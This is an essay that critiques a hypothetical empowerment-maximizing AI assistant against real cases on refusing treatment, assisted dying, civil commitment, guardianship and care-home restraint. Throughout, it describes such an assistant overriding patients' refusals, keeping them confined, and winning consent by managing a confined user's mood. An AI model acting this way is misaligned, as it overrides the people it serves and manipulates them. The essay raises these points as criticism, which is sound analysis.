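In 2001, a British woman known in court as Ms B became paralyzed from the neck down and dependent on a ventilator after bleeding in her spinal cord. When her doctors refused her request to stop the ventilation, she went to the High Court. In *Re B* (2002), Dame Elizabeth Butler-Sloss ruled that Ms B had the capacity to decide and that the hospital had been treating her unlawfully. The judge warned doctors not to confuse a patient's capacity with the gravity of her choice, since an unusual choice may reflect different values. Ms B moved to another hospital, which respected her refusal, and she died soon afterwards.

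An empowerment-maximizing assistant would have sided with the first hospital. With a good computer interface, Ms B might have had 10 bits of empowerment for another twenty years, or 200 bit-years, and refusing ventilation left her with none. The assistant would also have agreed with the doctors who thought she could not choose properly until she had tried rehabilitation. The judge rejected that argument. After rehabilitation, and after each later program, the assistant would have had the same reason to propose another.

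A car crash in 1983 left Nancy Cruzan permanently unconscious, and her parents asked a Missouri hospital to stop feeding her through a tube. Missouri required clear and convincing evidence that she would have wanted this. In *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Department of Health* (1990), the US Supreme Court upheld the requirement by five votes to four, while assuming that a competent person has a constitutional right to refuse such treatment. Her parents found more witnesses to her wishes, a Missouri judge accepted the evidence, and she died that December.

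An empowerment-maximizing assistant would have opposed Cruzan's parents whatever the witnesses said, unless it was certain that she would never wake.

Chief Justice Rehnquist justified Missouri's rule partly by arguing that someone can later correct a mistaken decision to continue treatment, but not a mistaken withdrawal. This is an argument for keeping options open. Justice Brennan answered in dissent that both mistakes are irrevocable for the patient, because she cannot get back the years she spent in a condition she would have rejected. His reply depends on counting unwanted life as a loss, which is impossible on a scale whose lowest value is zero.

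### An earlier self who disagrees

Unlike Cruzan, a person with dementia may have present wishes that conflict with her earlier ones. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (not Gerald Dworkin) discusses Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student had described as one of the happiest people he knew. Dworkin asks what doctors should do if Margo, while still well, had signed a document refusing lifesaving treatment in case she ever developed the disease.

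He thinks they should follow the document. People have experiential interests, such as enjoying music or a good meal, and critical interests, which concern what makes their lives as a whole a success. Margo can still enjoy things, but she can no longer form a view about how her life should go. Her earlier view is therefore her only exercise of autonomy on that question, and overriding it for her present pleasures would spoil the life she had tried to shape.

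The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser disagreed in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995). She argued that many people live from day to day, without a settled plan for their lives that a long illness would ruin. People who sign advance directives often know little about dementia and cannot revise their instructions once they have experienced it. Doctors who followed Margo's instructions would withhold treatment from a woman who enjoys her life because of an opinion she no longer holds. Dresser wanted doctors to consider Margo's present condition.

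In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska questions a premise of Ronald Dworkin's. She argues that many people with Alzheimer's disease still care about things, and think it would be wrong to lose them, long after losing the ability to plan. On this view, if Margo still values something, doctors should help her act on it.

Like Dresser, an empowerment-maximizing assistant would treat Margo. But it would also treat her if she were frightened and in pain every day, whereas Dresser's argument from present welfare would support letting her die in that case.

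In England, the Mental Capacity Act takes a position between Ronald Dworkin's and Dresser's. An adult can refuse treatment in advance, and doctors must comply. If the refusal could lead to her death, she must put it in writing, sign it before a witness and state that it applies even if her life is at risk. The refusal lapses if she later does something clearly inconsistent with it. It is arguable whether enjoying her days counts as inconsistent, so a person who wants a refusal like Margo's to hold should state in the document that it applies even if she seems happy.

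### Comfort over longer survival

Suppose a woman with advanced cancer could live twelve months with more chemotherapy, but she would be too tired to do much and would have only 6 bits of empowerment. Without it, she would live nine months with 8 bits. Both options total 72 bit-months, so an assistant that maximizes her total empowerment would be indifferent between them. If the drugs tired her slightly more, it would advise against them, even though they would extend her life.

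An AI that maximizes a patient's empowerment ignores how she feels, so it would count pain relief that made her drowsy as a pure loss. It would see an even greater loss in the deep sedation that doctors sometimes offer in the last days of life, when nothing else relieves a patient's distress. In *Vacco v. Quill* (1997), the US Supreme Court accepted that a doctor may give painkillers that might hasten death if the aim is to relieve pain.

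Palliative care aims to relieve symptoms and distress, but patients often fear that accepting it means dying sooner. Jennifer Temel and colleagues tested this in *Early Palliative Care for Patients with Metastatic Non-Small-Cell Lung Cancer* (2010) by randomly assigning 151 newly diagnosed patients to standard cancer treatment, with or without regular visits from a palliative care team. After twelve weeks, patients who saw the team had a better quality of life, and 16% of them had symptoms of depression, compared with 38% of the others. Fewer of them had aggressive treatment at the end of life, 33% against 54%. They also lived longer, a median of 11.6 months against 8.9.

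Patients in the trial did not have to give up cancer treatment. A later analysis found that both groups received about the same number of courses of chemotherapy, but patients given early palliative care were less likely to have it in their last two months of life. The trial is good evidence that patients can add palliative care to cancer treatment without shortening their lives, but weaker evidence about patients who stop cancer treatment altogether.

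Later trials have not reliably confirmed the gain in survival. Marie Bakitas and colleagues (2015) compared starting palliative care at once with starting it three months later in 207 patients with advanced cancer. After a year, 63% of the early group and 48% of the delayed group were alive, but the two groups reported similar quality of life. Dio Kavalieratos and colleagues (2016) pooled trials of palliative care for serious illness and found better quality of life but no reliable effect on survival. They estimated a 10% lower death rate, with a margin of error from 31% lower to 17% higher.

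The evidence therefore doesn't show that palliative care lengthens life, but it gives no sign that such care shortens life much. An assistant that knew of these trials would have its own reasons to recommend palliative care early, since patients can do more when they are less depressed and in less pain. The conflict remains for patients who would give up time for comfort, by stopping a drug that works or by accepting sedation.

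### Where doctors may help a patient die

Oregon has allowed doctors to help terminally ill patients die since 1997. Patients must be adults, able to make their own health care decisions and likely to die within six months, and they must take the lethal drug themselves. In the Netherlands and Canada, a doctor usually administers it. Dutch law requires unbearable suffering with no prospect of improvement, and Canadian law requires a grievous and irremediable condition, but neither requires that the patient be close to death.

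| | Oregon | Netherlands | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest full year | 2025 | 2025 | 2024 |
| Assisted deaths | 400 | 10,341 | 16,499 |
| Share of all deaths | 1.0% | 6% | 5.1% |

The Oregon figures come from the Oregon Health Authority's *Oregon Death with Dignity Act 2025 Data Summary* (2026) and the Canadian ones from Health Canada's *Sixth Annual Report on Medical Assistance in Dying in Canada* (2025). The Dutch total comes from the Regional Euthanasia Review Committees, as reported in NL Times' *10,341 euthanasia deaths last year, up 3.8%; Fifth fewer mental health-related requests* (2026). It has risen faster than deaths in general. The committees wrote in an earlier report that they did not know exactly why the number keeps growing, though changing views on patients' autonomy seemed to play a part. In Canada, annual growth in assisted deaths slowed from 36.8% in 2020 to 6.9% in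 2024. The Government of British Columbia's *B.C. Medical Assistance in Dying Statistical Report* counts 3,189 deaths in the province in 2025, about 6% more than in 2024.

Oregon's doctors report why their patients asked for help to die. Of the 400 people who died this way in 2025, 89% were concerned about losing autonomy, and the same share about being less able to do the things that made life enjoyable. Loss of dignity concerned 65%, being a burden on family or caregivers 40%, pain or the fear of it 37%, and the cost of treatment 6%. The two most common concerns, both far more common than pain, are close to what empowerment measures. An assistant that maximizes empowerment would try to restore these patients' abilities, which many of them might welcome, but it could not accept their conclusion that what remained was no longer worth having.

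Many people who get permission for an assisted death never use it. In Oregon, 67% of the 5,520 people who have received a prescription for lethal drugs since 1997 have died by taking them. In Canada, 4,017 people who had asked for an assisted death died of another cause in 2024, and 1,661 of them had never chosen a date. Health Canada cites studies in which approval eased patients' distress over losing control, even when they were unsure whether they would use it.

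The House of Commons twice passed a bill to allow assisted dying in England and Wales for adults with less than six months to live, though its majority fell from 55 to 23. The bill ran out of time in the House of Lords in April 2026, according to Fox and James in *MPs urged to ‘grasp opportunity’ as assisted dying Bill back in Parliament*. Lauren Edwards, a Labour MP, reintroduced it almost unchanged, and MPs rejected it on September 11 by 286 votes to 270. That bill can go no further, but Mondaq's *Assisted Dying Bill Falls At Second Reading* (2026) notes that another MP or the government could introduce a new one.

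Several American states have moved toward Oregon's model. Delaware's governor signed a law in May 2025, and Illinois's governor signed one that December. The same month, New York's governor agreed to sign a bill once legislators had added safeguards. In *Canada’s MAiD Regime Faces a Reckoning*, a commentary critical of Canada's system, Vachon (2026) regrets that Illinois and France have pushed ahead despite Canada's experience.

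The Canadian government's Bill C-41 would permanently exclude from assisted dying people whose only condition is a mental illness, who would otherwise become eligible on March 17, 2027. It would also let people with an illness such as dementia request an assisted death before they lose the ability to consent. The Canadian Press' *Liberal MAID committee chair wants separate votes for mental illness, diseases* (2026) reported in November that MPs had voted 225 to 89 to send the bill to committee. Both houses must pass it before the March deadline.

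Justice minister Sean Fraser gave two reasons for the exclusion in CityNews' *Liberals set to table bill restricting access to MAID* (2026): doctors disagree about whether some mental illnesses are incurable, and people who can't get mental health care might turn to assisted death instead. An empowerment-maximizing assistant would oppose these deaths more strongly than any others, but only because a physically healthy young person has the most bits of empowerment to lose. Its answer would hardly depend on whether a treatment might still work, which is central for Fraser.

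### Asking in advance

Advocates of advance requests argue that requiring consent at the time of an assisted death makes people with dementia die earlier than they want, while they can still consent. Even an assistant concerned only with keeping someone alive would have to take this seriously. Suppose a man with dementia will arrange to die next year if he must consent at the time, but would wait three years if he could leave instructions. If the assistant can't change his mind, allowing the advance request gives him two more years.

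People can also wait too long. The broadcaster Esther Rantzen, who has terminal cancer, had planned and paid for a trip to an assisted-dying clinic in Switzerland. By the time MPs voted in September, she was too frail to travel.

The dispute between Ronald Dworkin and Dresser is sharper here, because the doctor would be ending a life and not just withholding treatment. Fraser has sided with Dresser. He said in Western Standard's *Alberta rejects advance MAID requests as Liberals expand access* that a patient who meets the conditions in her request but is still content with her life would not have access to an assisted death. Two assessors would have to find that she is suffering intolerably, and wait 30 days if they were unsure that her consent still held. Quebec has allowed advance requests since October 2024, and Fraser expects its rules to be consistent with the bill. Alberta has refused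 to allow advance requests.

Dutch law lets a doctor perform euthanasia based on a written request from someone who can no longer express her wishes, and in 2020 the Dutch Supreme Court confirmed that this covers advanced dementia. Such cases remain rare. In *Netherlands 2025 euthanasia report* (2026), Alex Schadenberg, who directs a campaign against euthanasia, counts 499 people with dementia who died by euthanasia in 2025, 11 of whom were no longer mentally competent. Nearly all the others could still confirm the request themselves.

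Inclusion Canada, a disability organization, welcomed the exclusion for mental illness but opposes advance requests altogether. Its chief executive, Krista Carr, called consent at the time "the most basic protection a person has," according to Freedom Bunker's *Canada Slams Brakes On Euthanasia For Mental Illness Indefinitely* (2026). Fraser's condition partly answers her objection because it would protect a contented patient, but it wouldn't protect a patient who is suffering and would still rather live if she could weigh the matter.

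### What the option to die is worth in bits

The option of dying adds almost nothing to the healthy climber's score, but it adds more for someone with few options left. A man who can still bring about only two outcomes has 1 bit of empowerment. If he may also choose death, he has three outcomes, or 1.58 bits.

Suppose he has six months to live, his abilities stay the same until the end, and the assistant counts each month equally. Without the option, those months are worth 6 bit-months. With it, each month he lives is worth 1.58 bit-months, so the total stays above 6 if he dies no more than 67 days early. The table gives this limit for people with different abilities. Its last column uses Heitzig and Potham's formula with all three settings at 1, which gives a limit of 6/N² months for someone with N outcomes.

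| Bits without the option | Limit under a plain sum | Limit under Heitzig and Potham's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37 minutes | 15 seconds |
| 5 | 1.6 days | 4 hours |
| 2 | 25 days | 11 days |
| 1 | 67 days | 46 days |

An empowerment-maximizing assistant could therefore support a right to die for people who can do almost nothing, if it expected them to use that right late. But the assistant would still gain by refusing on the day a person asked, so that person could rely on the option only if somebody else controlled it.

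The limits also grow as a person's ability shrinks, however the person feels. The limit is 67 days for a man with 1 bit of empowerment who is at peace, and 37 minutes for a woman with 10 bits who is in unbearable pain. By this measure, the option to die counts most for severely disabled people. Many disability advocates object to assisted-dying laws because they see the same attitude in those laws.

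### Arguments over the option itself

*The Philosophers' Brief* (1997) makes the best-known argument for a right to assistance in dying. The American philosophers Ronald Dworkin, Thomas Nagel, Robert Nozick, John Rawls, Thomas Scanlon and Judith Jarvis Thomson submitted it to the US Supreme Court, though they disagreed about much else in politics. They argued that a free society leaves the most personal decisions to the individual, including how to face death. Some people want to hold on as long as they can and others think this would disfigure their lives, and the philosophers argued that the state should not impose either conviction.

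The Court had already assumed in Cruzan's case that a patient may refuse life support. The six philosophers saw no moral difference between a doctor who withdraws treatment because the patient wants to die and a doctor who helps the patient die in another way for the same reason. They thought both acts wrong without the patient's consent and permissible with it. They accepted that some patients ask to die because of depression or pressure, and that states may require checks, but argued that a complete ban protects those patients by denying help to everyone whose decision is sound.

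That June, the Court unanimously rejected the claim. It held that a patient who refuses treatment dies of her disease, while a patient who receives assistance dies of what the doctor provides, and that states may rely on this distinction. It also accepted that states have an interest in protecting vulnerable people, and left states free to legalize or forbid assistance.

The brief is strongest against the idea that the doctor's role alone makes the difference, because Ms B's second hospital knew that she would die and acted on her wishes. It is weaker on mistakes, because it assumes that checks can identify most patients who are depressed or under pressure. In Oregon in 2025, doctors referred only two patients for a psychiatric evaluation. The rest may all have been clear-headed, or the doctors may have missed some who were not.

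J. David Velleman argues in *Against the Right to Die* (1992) that merely having the option to ask for death can harm a patient, even though she might use it wisely. He compares it to a dinner invitation. Before you are invited, you can stay home without having chosen to. Afterwards, staying home means declining, and your host may ask for a reason. Similarly, once a patient can ask for death, she goes on living by choice, and relatives who are paying for her care or losing sleep may expect her to justify it. If she can't justify it to them, it may become reasonable for her to die, although she would have been better off without the choice.

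Empowerment doesn't measure this harm. Before the invitation, the only outcome was staying at home uninvited. Now there are two, going and declining, so the count rises even though the original outcome is gone. A patient's score would fall only if the option to die changed how others treat her, for example if her family stopped driving her to see friends. The strain of having to justify her existence would not lower it.

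Velleman thought assisted death is sometimes justified but opposed giving every patient a formal right to it. The obvious objection is that patients on life support already live by choice, because they can refuse treatment at any time, and almost nobody wants to take that right away to spare them the burden of choosing. The Canadians who never set a date also seem to have found the option a comfort, but they had all asked for it. Velleman is mainly concerned about patients who never wanted to think about the question, and the Canadian statistics don't include them.

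### Who asks

Disability-rights groups argue that under assisted-dying laws, others try to stop a healthy person who wants to die but may offer to help a disabled person do so. People who need daily care may also ask to die because the care is poor or because they feel they are a burden. The British actor Liz Carr campaigned against the English bill over its safeguards. The Royal College of Psychiatrists and the Royal College of Physicians raised concerns about protecting vulnerable people from coercion.

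Supporters of assisted dying answer that the people who use it are mostly privileged. Of those who used it in Oregon in 2025, half had a university degree, 94% were white, 92% were in hospice care and everyone whose insurance status was known was insured. Margaret Battin and colleagues (2007) looked at ten potentially vulnerable groups in Oregon and the Netherlands, including the poor, the uninsured and the physically disabled. They found higher use only among people with AIDS.

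Canada's wider law makes the question harder. In 2024, natural death was reasonably foreseeable for 95.6% of people who had an assisted death. Of those in this group who answered a question about disability, 31.6% said they had one. That is not high for people with a median age of 78, since Statistics Canada's 2022 survey found that about 40% of Canadians over 65 have a disability. Among the other 732 people, the figure was 61.5%. Disability is overrepresented there partly because the law makes a serious illness, disease or disability a condition of eligibility. Critics object to exactly this, because the law offers death for a condition that people can live with for decades.

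Canada's official figures do not show a link between poverty and medical assistance in dying. Health Canada found that recipients do not disproportionately come from poorer neighborhoods, and that only 0.1% needed disability support services and did not receive them. It warns that the first finding describes neighborhoods, not individual patients. The second relies on forms filled in by doctors and nurses, who may not know what a patient went without.

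Cardus' *Latest Data Confirm MAiD Has Gone from Exceptional to Routine* (2025), a statement by a Canadian think tank critical of the law, notes that about 58% of those near death and 63% of the others reported emotional distress, anxiety, fear or existential suffering. Such distress is common among dying people and doesn't by itself show that anyone was neglected. Angelus News' *Canada drops plan to allow euthanasia for mental illness* cites another Cardus study, which found disproportionately high use among vulnerable groups, including people with mental illness. The two sides may be comparing different populations. Depression and disability are more common among seriously ill people than among the public, so a group can be overrepresented compared with all Canadians but not compared with Canadians who died of the same diseases.

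### Evidence that could narrow the dispute

Researchers could test whether vulnerable people are more likely to ask for an assisted death by comparing the income, housing and home care use of each person who had one with those of similar patients who died of the same illness without assistance. If poor or isolated patients were more likely to ask, critics would have a strong case for better services and tighter checks. Otherwise, critics would have to rely on the principle that the law shouldn't single out illness and disability.

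Velleman's argument is also testable in Delaware and Illinois, which had many seriously ill residents before their laws took effect and still do. Interviewers could ask patients there who have not requested assistance whether they feel they have to explain to their families why they want to go on living, and ask the same of patients in states where the law has not changed. A clear rise after legalization in the share who say yes would support Velleman and show that an assistant can harm people by adding options.

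Research on patients who want comfort more than time still lacks a trial that randomly assigns willing patients with advanced cancer to continue or stop a treatment of doubtful benefit, with good palliative care for both groups. To study advance requests, researchers could ask people in the early stages of dementia what they would want later, then record how content they are as the illness progresses. The results would support Dresser's position if many people who had expected to find their lives unbearable did not.

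These results would not settle Ms B's case. Her doctors could have shown her good evidence that most people on ventilators come to value their lives, and she might have listened and still refused. Anyone who thinks the refusal was hers to make will want her to have that evidence before she decides. An empowerment-maximizing assistant will also try to keep the ventilator on after she refuses.

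## Confinement for a person's own safety

In the earlier comparison of freedom and confinement, an assistant kept a climber at home because this cut her death rate from 1% a year to 0.2%. That reduction was hypothetical, but researchers have followed people whom courts, psychiatric hospitals and care homes confined for their own protection, to see whether they were safer. A designer can use those findings instead of an assumed figure.

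### Detention under the US Constitution

In 1957, a Florida judge committed Kenneth Donaldson to a state hospital at his father's request, after doctors diagnosed him with paranoid schizophrenia. The hospital held him for almost fifteen years, although he was not dangerous, and gave him little except custody. A friend and a halfway house both offered to look after him, but the superintendent refused to let him go. In *O'Connor v. Donaldson* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that a state may not, "without more," confine a harmless person who can live safely in freedom, alone or with the help of willing family or friends. The Court added that mental illness alone doesn't disqualify a person from "preferring his home to the comforts of an institution."

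The Court did not say what "more" would be enough to justify confinement. Chan Robles' *The Problem of Civil Commitment*, a legal commentary, notes that the justices avoided deciding whether committed patients have a right to treatment. The justices required only that Donaldson be safe enough to manage outside, not as safe as he was in the hospital. An empowerment-maximizing assistant has no such threshold, since any reduction in his risk of death would count in favor of keeping him confined.

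Four years later, in *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court decided how strong a state's evidence must be to commit someone. Frank Addington's mother had asked a Texas court to commit him indefinitely. The justices required "clear and convincing" evidence, which is more than the balance of probabilities used in most civil cases but less than the proof beyond reasonable doubt required in criminal cases. They thought psychiatric diagnosis was too uncertain for a state ever to meet the criminal standard. *Clear but Unconvincing*, a law review article, argues that they should have required it anyway, because the lower standard harms patients' health and makes the public less safe.

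Judges who put a number on the "clear and convincing" standard tend to say about 75%. Someone who commits people only when at least 75% sure is treating a mistaken commitment as three times as bad as a mistaken release, because at 75% the expected harms of committing and releasing are equal.

States also limit how long a commitment lasts. In Pennsylvania, an emergency doctor can detain someone for up to five days. A court may then extend the stay by 20 days, and later by 90 or 180, but someone must justify the commitment again each time.

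### Cheshire West and the contented resident

Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows a state to deprive people of liberty only through a lawful procedure, and gives them the right to challenge it in court. In the Cheshire West case (2014), the UK Supreme Court considered whether this applied to three people with learning disabilities who lacked the capacity to choose where they lived. One was a young woman who lived happily with a foster mother. By a majority, the Court held that all three were deprived of their liberty. Its "acid test" was whether a person is under continuous supervision and control and not free to leave. Lady Hale wrote that comfortable living arrangements should make no difference.

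The ruling entitled far more people to an independent check. Care homes and hospitals in England made about 13,000 applications for authorization in the year before the ruling, and more than 300,000 a decade later. Councils could not keep up, and many residents waited months for an assessment.

In *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026), seven justices of the UK Supreme Court unanimously overruled *Cheshire West*. Northern Ireland's health minister wanted to issue a code of practice under which people who lack capacity could still consent to their living arrangements by expressing their wishes and feelings, and the justices allowed it. They said courts must look at the whole situation, including the type, duration, effects and purpose of the restrictions and how normal the setting is. Someone who lacks capacity may still give or withhold "valid consent" if she is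 aware enough of her situation to know and communicate whether she is happy with it. Nobody should infer consent if there is serious doubt.

Empowerment is closer to the old test than the new one, because it depends on whether a person could leave, not on whether she is content. But the 2026 justices also criticized the acid test for ignoring the limits that come from a person's own condition, and empowerment does take those limits into account. If a woman can't walk as far as the front door, locking it removes no outcome she could have reached, and her score stays the same. Lady Hale thought that if a living arrangement would deprive her of her liberty, it must also deprive a disabled person of theirs. An empowerment-maximizing assistant has no reason to make that comparison, so it would most readily lock in the people who are least able to leave.

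Solicitors Journal's *Re AR* describes one of the first rulings under the new test. AR, a 25-year-old man with severe learning disabilities and autism, lives under continuous supervision. Staff restrict his access to the community and physically redirect him when necessary. Judge Burrows found that AR did not understand his situation well enough to consent, but that AR was not deprived of liberty because the restrictions protected him and helped him take part in daily life. Under the acid test, AR would almost certainly have qualified for the safeguards.

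Residents who object to their confinement are in a stronger position. In one case, a resident's protests against a curfew helped to show a deprivation of liberty (Promoting Open Justice in the Court of Protection, *P’s objections to early evening curfew are “compelling” evidence of deprivation*, 2026). In another, a judge said that a woman who objected as loudly and often as her condition allowed was "the very exemplar" of why safeguards exist, not a marginal case (Promoting Open Justice in the Court of Protection, *Contesting deprivation of liberty post-AGNI*, 2026).

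Mencap, Mind and the National Autistic Society called the Supreme Court's ruling the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation, according to The Justice Gap's *Supreme Court ruling ‘sets us back decades and removes safeguards’*. They fear that hundreds of thousands of people could lose independent reviews and advocates. The Care Quality Commission's *CQC statement on the Supreme Court's judgment on deprivation of liberty* partly addresses this concern by saying that providers must still act in residents' best interests, whether or not the law counts them as deprived of liberty. But this leaves providers to judge their own conduct. Mondaq's *Supreme Court Overhauls Deprivation Of Liberty Test In Landmark Judgment* notes that nobody can appeal the ruling to the European Court of Human Rights, because it didn't arise from an individual's claim.

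The charities' worry seems well founded for people who never complain. Some are content, while others have learned that complaining gets them nowhere, and an outsider can tell them apart only by visiting. An AI assistant would make this harder because it could influence a confined user's mood as well as her movements. If contentment counted as consent, the assistant could gain permission for the confinement by keeping her calm.

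### Guardianship and the Spears case

Guardianship, called conservatorship in some US states, can control a person without physically confining her. A court gives someone else the power to decide where an adult lives, how she spends money or which treatment she receives. The National Council on Disability, a US federal agency, reported in *Beyond Guardianship* (2018) that an estimated 1.3 million American adults lived under guardianship, and that these arrangements usually last until the person dies. Better figures don't exist because many states don't track how many guardianships they have or how many end.

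The singer Britney Spears came under a conservatorship in February 2008, after two involuntary psychiatric stays. For most of the next thirteen years, her father controlled her money and much of her life. She released four albums and performed in Las Vegas for four years, but she couldn't choose her lawyer. In June 2021 she told a Los Angeles judge that her conservators had made her work and take lithium against her will, and had not let her have a contraceptive device removed. She also said she hadn't known she could ask to end the conservatorship. The judge ended it that November.

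Her case illustrates why guardianships seldom end. If a person does well, her guardian can say that the arrangement is working, and if she does badly, that she needs it. An assistant would make the same error if it saw that its confined user was still alive and concluded that confinement had saved her. It needs to know how she would have done if left alone, which it cannot observe while she is confined.

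Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) says that disabled people have legal capacity "on an equal basis with others." In 2014, the committee that monitors the convention concluded that countries must abolish arrangements in which one person decides for another, not just offer alternatives. It said that if nobody can find out what someone wants, others should act on the best interpretation of her will and preferences, not on their view of her best interests. The committee also rejected capacity tests as grounds for taking away someone's right to decide, which conflicts with England's Mental Capacity Act.

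Melvyn Freeman and colleagues (2015) objected in *The Lancet Psychiatry* that the committee's reading would leave some people in a psychotic crisis without treatment they urgently need. The committee's comments don't bind governments. When Australia and Canada ratified the convention, they declared that they understood it to permit substituted decisions in some circumstances, and the United States has not ratified it. The committee and its critics also differ less when a woman cannot communicate at all, because whoever interprets her will in effect be deciding for her. They differ more over someone who can say what she wants but whose reasons strike others as poor.

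The committee's alternative is supported decision-making. A person chooses people she trusts to help her understand her options, think them through and tell others what she has decided, but the decision remains hers. Jenny Hatch, a Virginia woman with Down syndrome, was living in a group home and wanted to live with friends who employed her in their thrift shop, while her mother and stepfather sought guardianship. A judge made the friends her guardians in 2013, but for one year only, and told them to help her make her own decisions. In 2015, Texas passed the first US law recognizing supported decision-making agreements, and many other states have followed.

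Evidence about its effects comes mostly from small pilot projects, whose participants often report more confidence and control. These participants are probably not typical, because they volunteered and had friends willing to help them. No large trial has compared their safety with that of people under guardianship.

An empowerment-maximizing assistant could help a person make her own decisions, because it can explain a lease or a prescription at any hour. But whenever she was deciding about something dangerous, its objective would favor some answers over others. If it could also overrule her, it would be her guardian.

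### The patients doctors disagree about

Comparing people whom doctors commit with people they release doesn't show what commitment does, because doctors try to commit those in most danger. Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy (2025), in *A Danger to Self and Others*, avoid this problem by studying evaluations in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where the next free emergency doctor takes each case. Commitment rates vary widely between doctors, from 64% for one near the bottom of the range to 93% for one near the top. Which doctor a patient gets is therefore close to random, but it affects her chance of being committed.

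The study covered 16,630 first evaluations of adults under 65 between 2014 and 2023. It compared patients only with others who came to the same hospital on similar shifts. Patients' recorded characteristics predicted whether they would be committed but not how readily their doctor committed people, as expected if doctors were assigned by chance. The method measures the effect of commitment on people whom some doctors would commit and others would release, an estimated 43% of those evaluated.

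Commitment harmed these judgment-call patients. Without it, about 1.1% would have died by suicide or overdose within three months. Commitment raised that share by 1.0 percentage point (confidence interval roughly 0.2 to 1.8) and raised the share charged with a violent crime from 3.3% to 5.9%. A simple comparison of committed and released patients showed no significant difference in either outcome, so an assistant that learned from the raw records would have missed the harm.

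Committed patients earned $1,128 less in the following quarter, and among those who had not recently used a homeless shelter, more went to one. Commitment didn't lead to more outpatient care or more people filling their prescriptions. The researchers suspect that losing work and housing outweighed any benefit of hospital care, though they could not test every explanation.

The writer Freddie deBoer, in *The New York Fed's New Involuntary Commitment Paper is Methodologically Shaky*, objects that the committed and released patients may have differed in how ill they were. He describes the judgment calls as patients on whom two doctors disagreed, but each patient saw only one doctor. The study compares the patients of stricter and more lenient doctors, so a difference in severity would matter only if sicker patients tended to get stricter doctors. A better objection is that lenient doctors may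 also do something else that benefits patients, such as arranging help at home, and the method would then credit their patients' survival to release alone. The researchers acknowledge that no test can fully rule this out.

The result also comes from a preliminary paper on one county, which commits 78% of the people it evaluates. In a place that commits only 30%, the borderline cases would be sicker and might benefit from commitment. The paper's estimate of about 17 extra deaths a year is based on a larger effect than the one at three months, which would imply about seven.

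### Evidence that commitment saves lives

The Allegheny study does not estimate the effect of commitment on patients whom every doctor would commit, such as a man who has just tried to hang himself and intends to try again. Commitment is most likely to save lives in this group, but doctors release none of these patients, so there is no comparison group.

The best evidence on people in acute danger comes from Eric Ross and colleagues (2024), who examined nearly 200,000 cases in which American veterans sought care for suicidal thoughts or attempts. Admission was associated with fewer attempts over the next year for veterans who had attempted suicide within the past day, but with no average difference for those with suicidal thoughts alone. The researchers estimated that admission lowered the risk of an attempt for 28% of patients and raised it for 24%. They used statistical adjustment rather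 than random assignment, and they studied psychiatric admission in general, not involuntary commitment specifically.

Brief interference may be enough in some emergencies. Richard Seiden (1978) traced 515 people who had been stopped from jumping off the Golden Gate Bridge between 1937 and 1971. About 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes. Nobody knows how many would have died if they had jumped elsewhere, and some may have had treatment afterwards, but the figure makes it hard to believe that most suicidal people will find another way. This fits the soft paternalist's case for briefly holding someone back.

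Some patients also come to agree with their detention. Stefan Priebe and colleagues (2009) interviewed 396 people a year after English hospitals had admitted them involuntarily, and 40% thought the admission had been justified. The researchers lost touch with many other patients, whose views may differ. Still, most of those interviewed did not give the later consent that defenders of commitment often predict.

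Compulsory treatment outside hospital might protect people with less disruption than confinement. Steve Kisely and colleagues (2013) found that people in Western Australia under court or medical orders to accept treatment in the community had a death rate about 38% lower over two years than similar patients without orders. The difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for how often patients saw mental health staff. Regular contact may therefore explain the benefit, and a service can offer that without an order. Three randomized trials of compulsory community treatment, with about 750 patients in all, found no clear reduction in hospital admissions.

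Daniel Chung and colleagues (2017) pooled 100 studies of discharged psychiatric patients and found a suicide rate of 1,132 per 100,000 person-years in the first three months after discharge, around a hundred times the world average. Much of this must reflect how ill patients already were when admitted, but some may come from the stay itself. Emanuel and colleagues cite research in which patients who felt coerced into hospital were more likely to attempt suicide later. Illness could also explain that link, since the most desperate patients may resist most.

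### Restraint in care homes

Care homes use belts, bed rails and fixed tables to prevent falls. But restraint can weaken muscles, and a resident who tries to climb over a rail falls from a greater height. Randomized trials can test whether the benefit or the harm is larger, because a home can change its policy for everybody.

Sascha Köpke and colleagues (2012) assigned 36 German nursing homes, with 4,449 residents, either to a program that trained staff to avoid restraints or to usual care. At the start, about 31% of residents in both groups were restrained. After six months the share was 22.6% in the program homes and 29.1% in the others, with no significant increase in falls or fractures in the program homes compared with the others. A later trial in 120 German homes found no clear advantage for a similar program. Ralph Möhler and colleagues (2023) reviewed 11 studies with about 19,000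 participants and concluded that such programs probably reduce the number of restrained residents by about 14%, with little or no effect on falls.

The trials give good evidence that homes can reduce restraint without increasing falls, though they measured injuries better than deaths. They don't show what would happen if a home unlocked its front door, because they studied belts and bed rails, and a resident with dementia who walks out in winter faces a different danger from one who gets out of bed.

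### The calculation with measured effects

Suppose an assistant can have a 40-year-old man committed. He has 10 bits of empowerment and forty years ahead of him. A typical stay in Allegheny County lasts 12.5 days. If his empowerment falls to 2 bits in the hospital, he loses 8 × 12.5/365 ≈ 0.27 bit-years during the stay, while he would lose 400 by dying. The table shows how commitment scores under three assumptions about his 1.1% risk of dying within three months.

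| Effect of commitment on the risk | Risk if committed | Change in expected bit-years |
|---|---|---|
| Halves it | 0.55% | +1.9 |
| None | 1.1% | −0.27 |
| Raises it as in Allegheny County | 2.1% | −4.3 |

If an assistant assumed the first row applied in a place where the third did, it would commit him and lower his expected empowerment by more than 4 bit-years. This would be a failure by the assistant's own measure, even without considering his rights.

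More data would not easily correct it. Under the plain sum, the stay is worthwhile if it prevents one death in about 1,500 commitments. A trial would need about 350,000 people in each group to detect so small an effect reliably, and the Allegheny study had 16,630 in total. When an effect is too small for research to detect, the decision depends on what the designers assumed about confinement. Under Addington, a judge must find clear and convincing evidence that a person is ill and dangerous, while the assistant would act on a 0.07% chance of saving the person's life.

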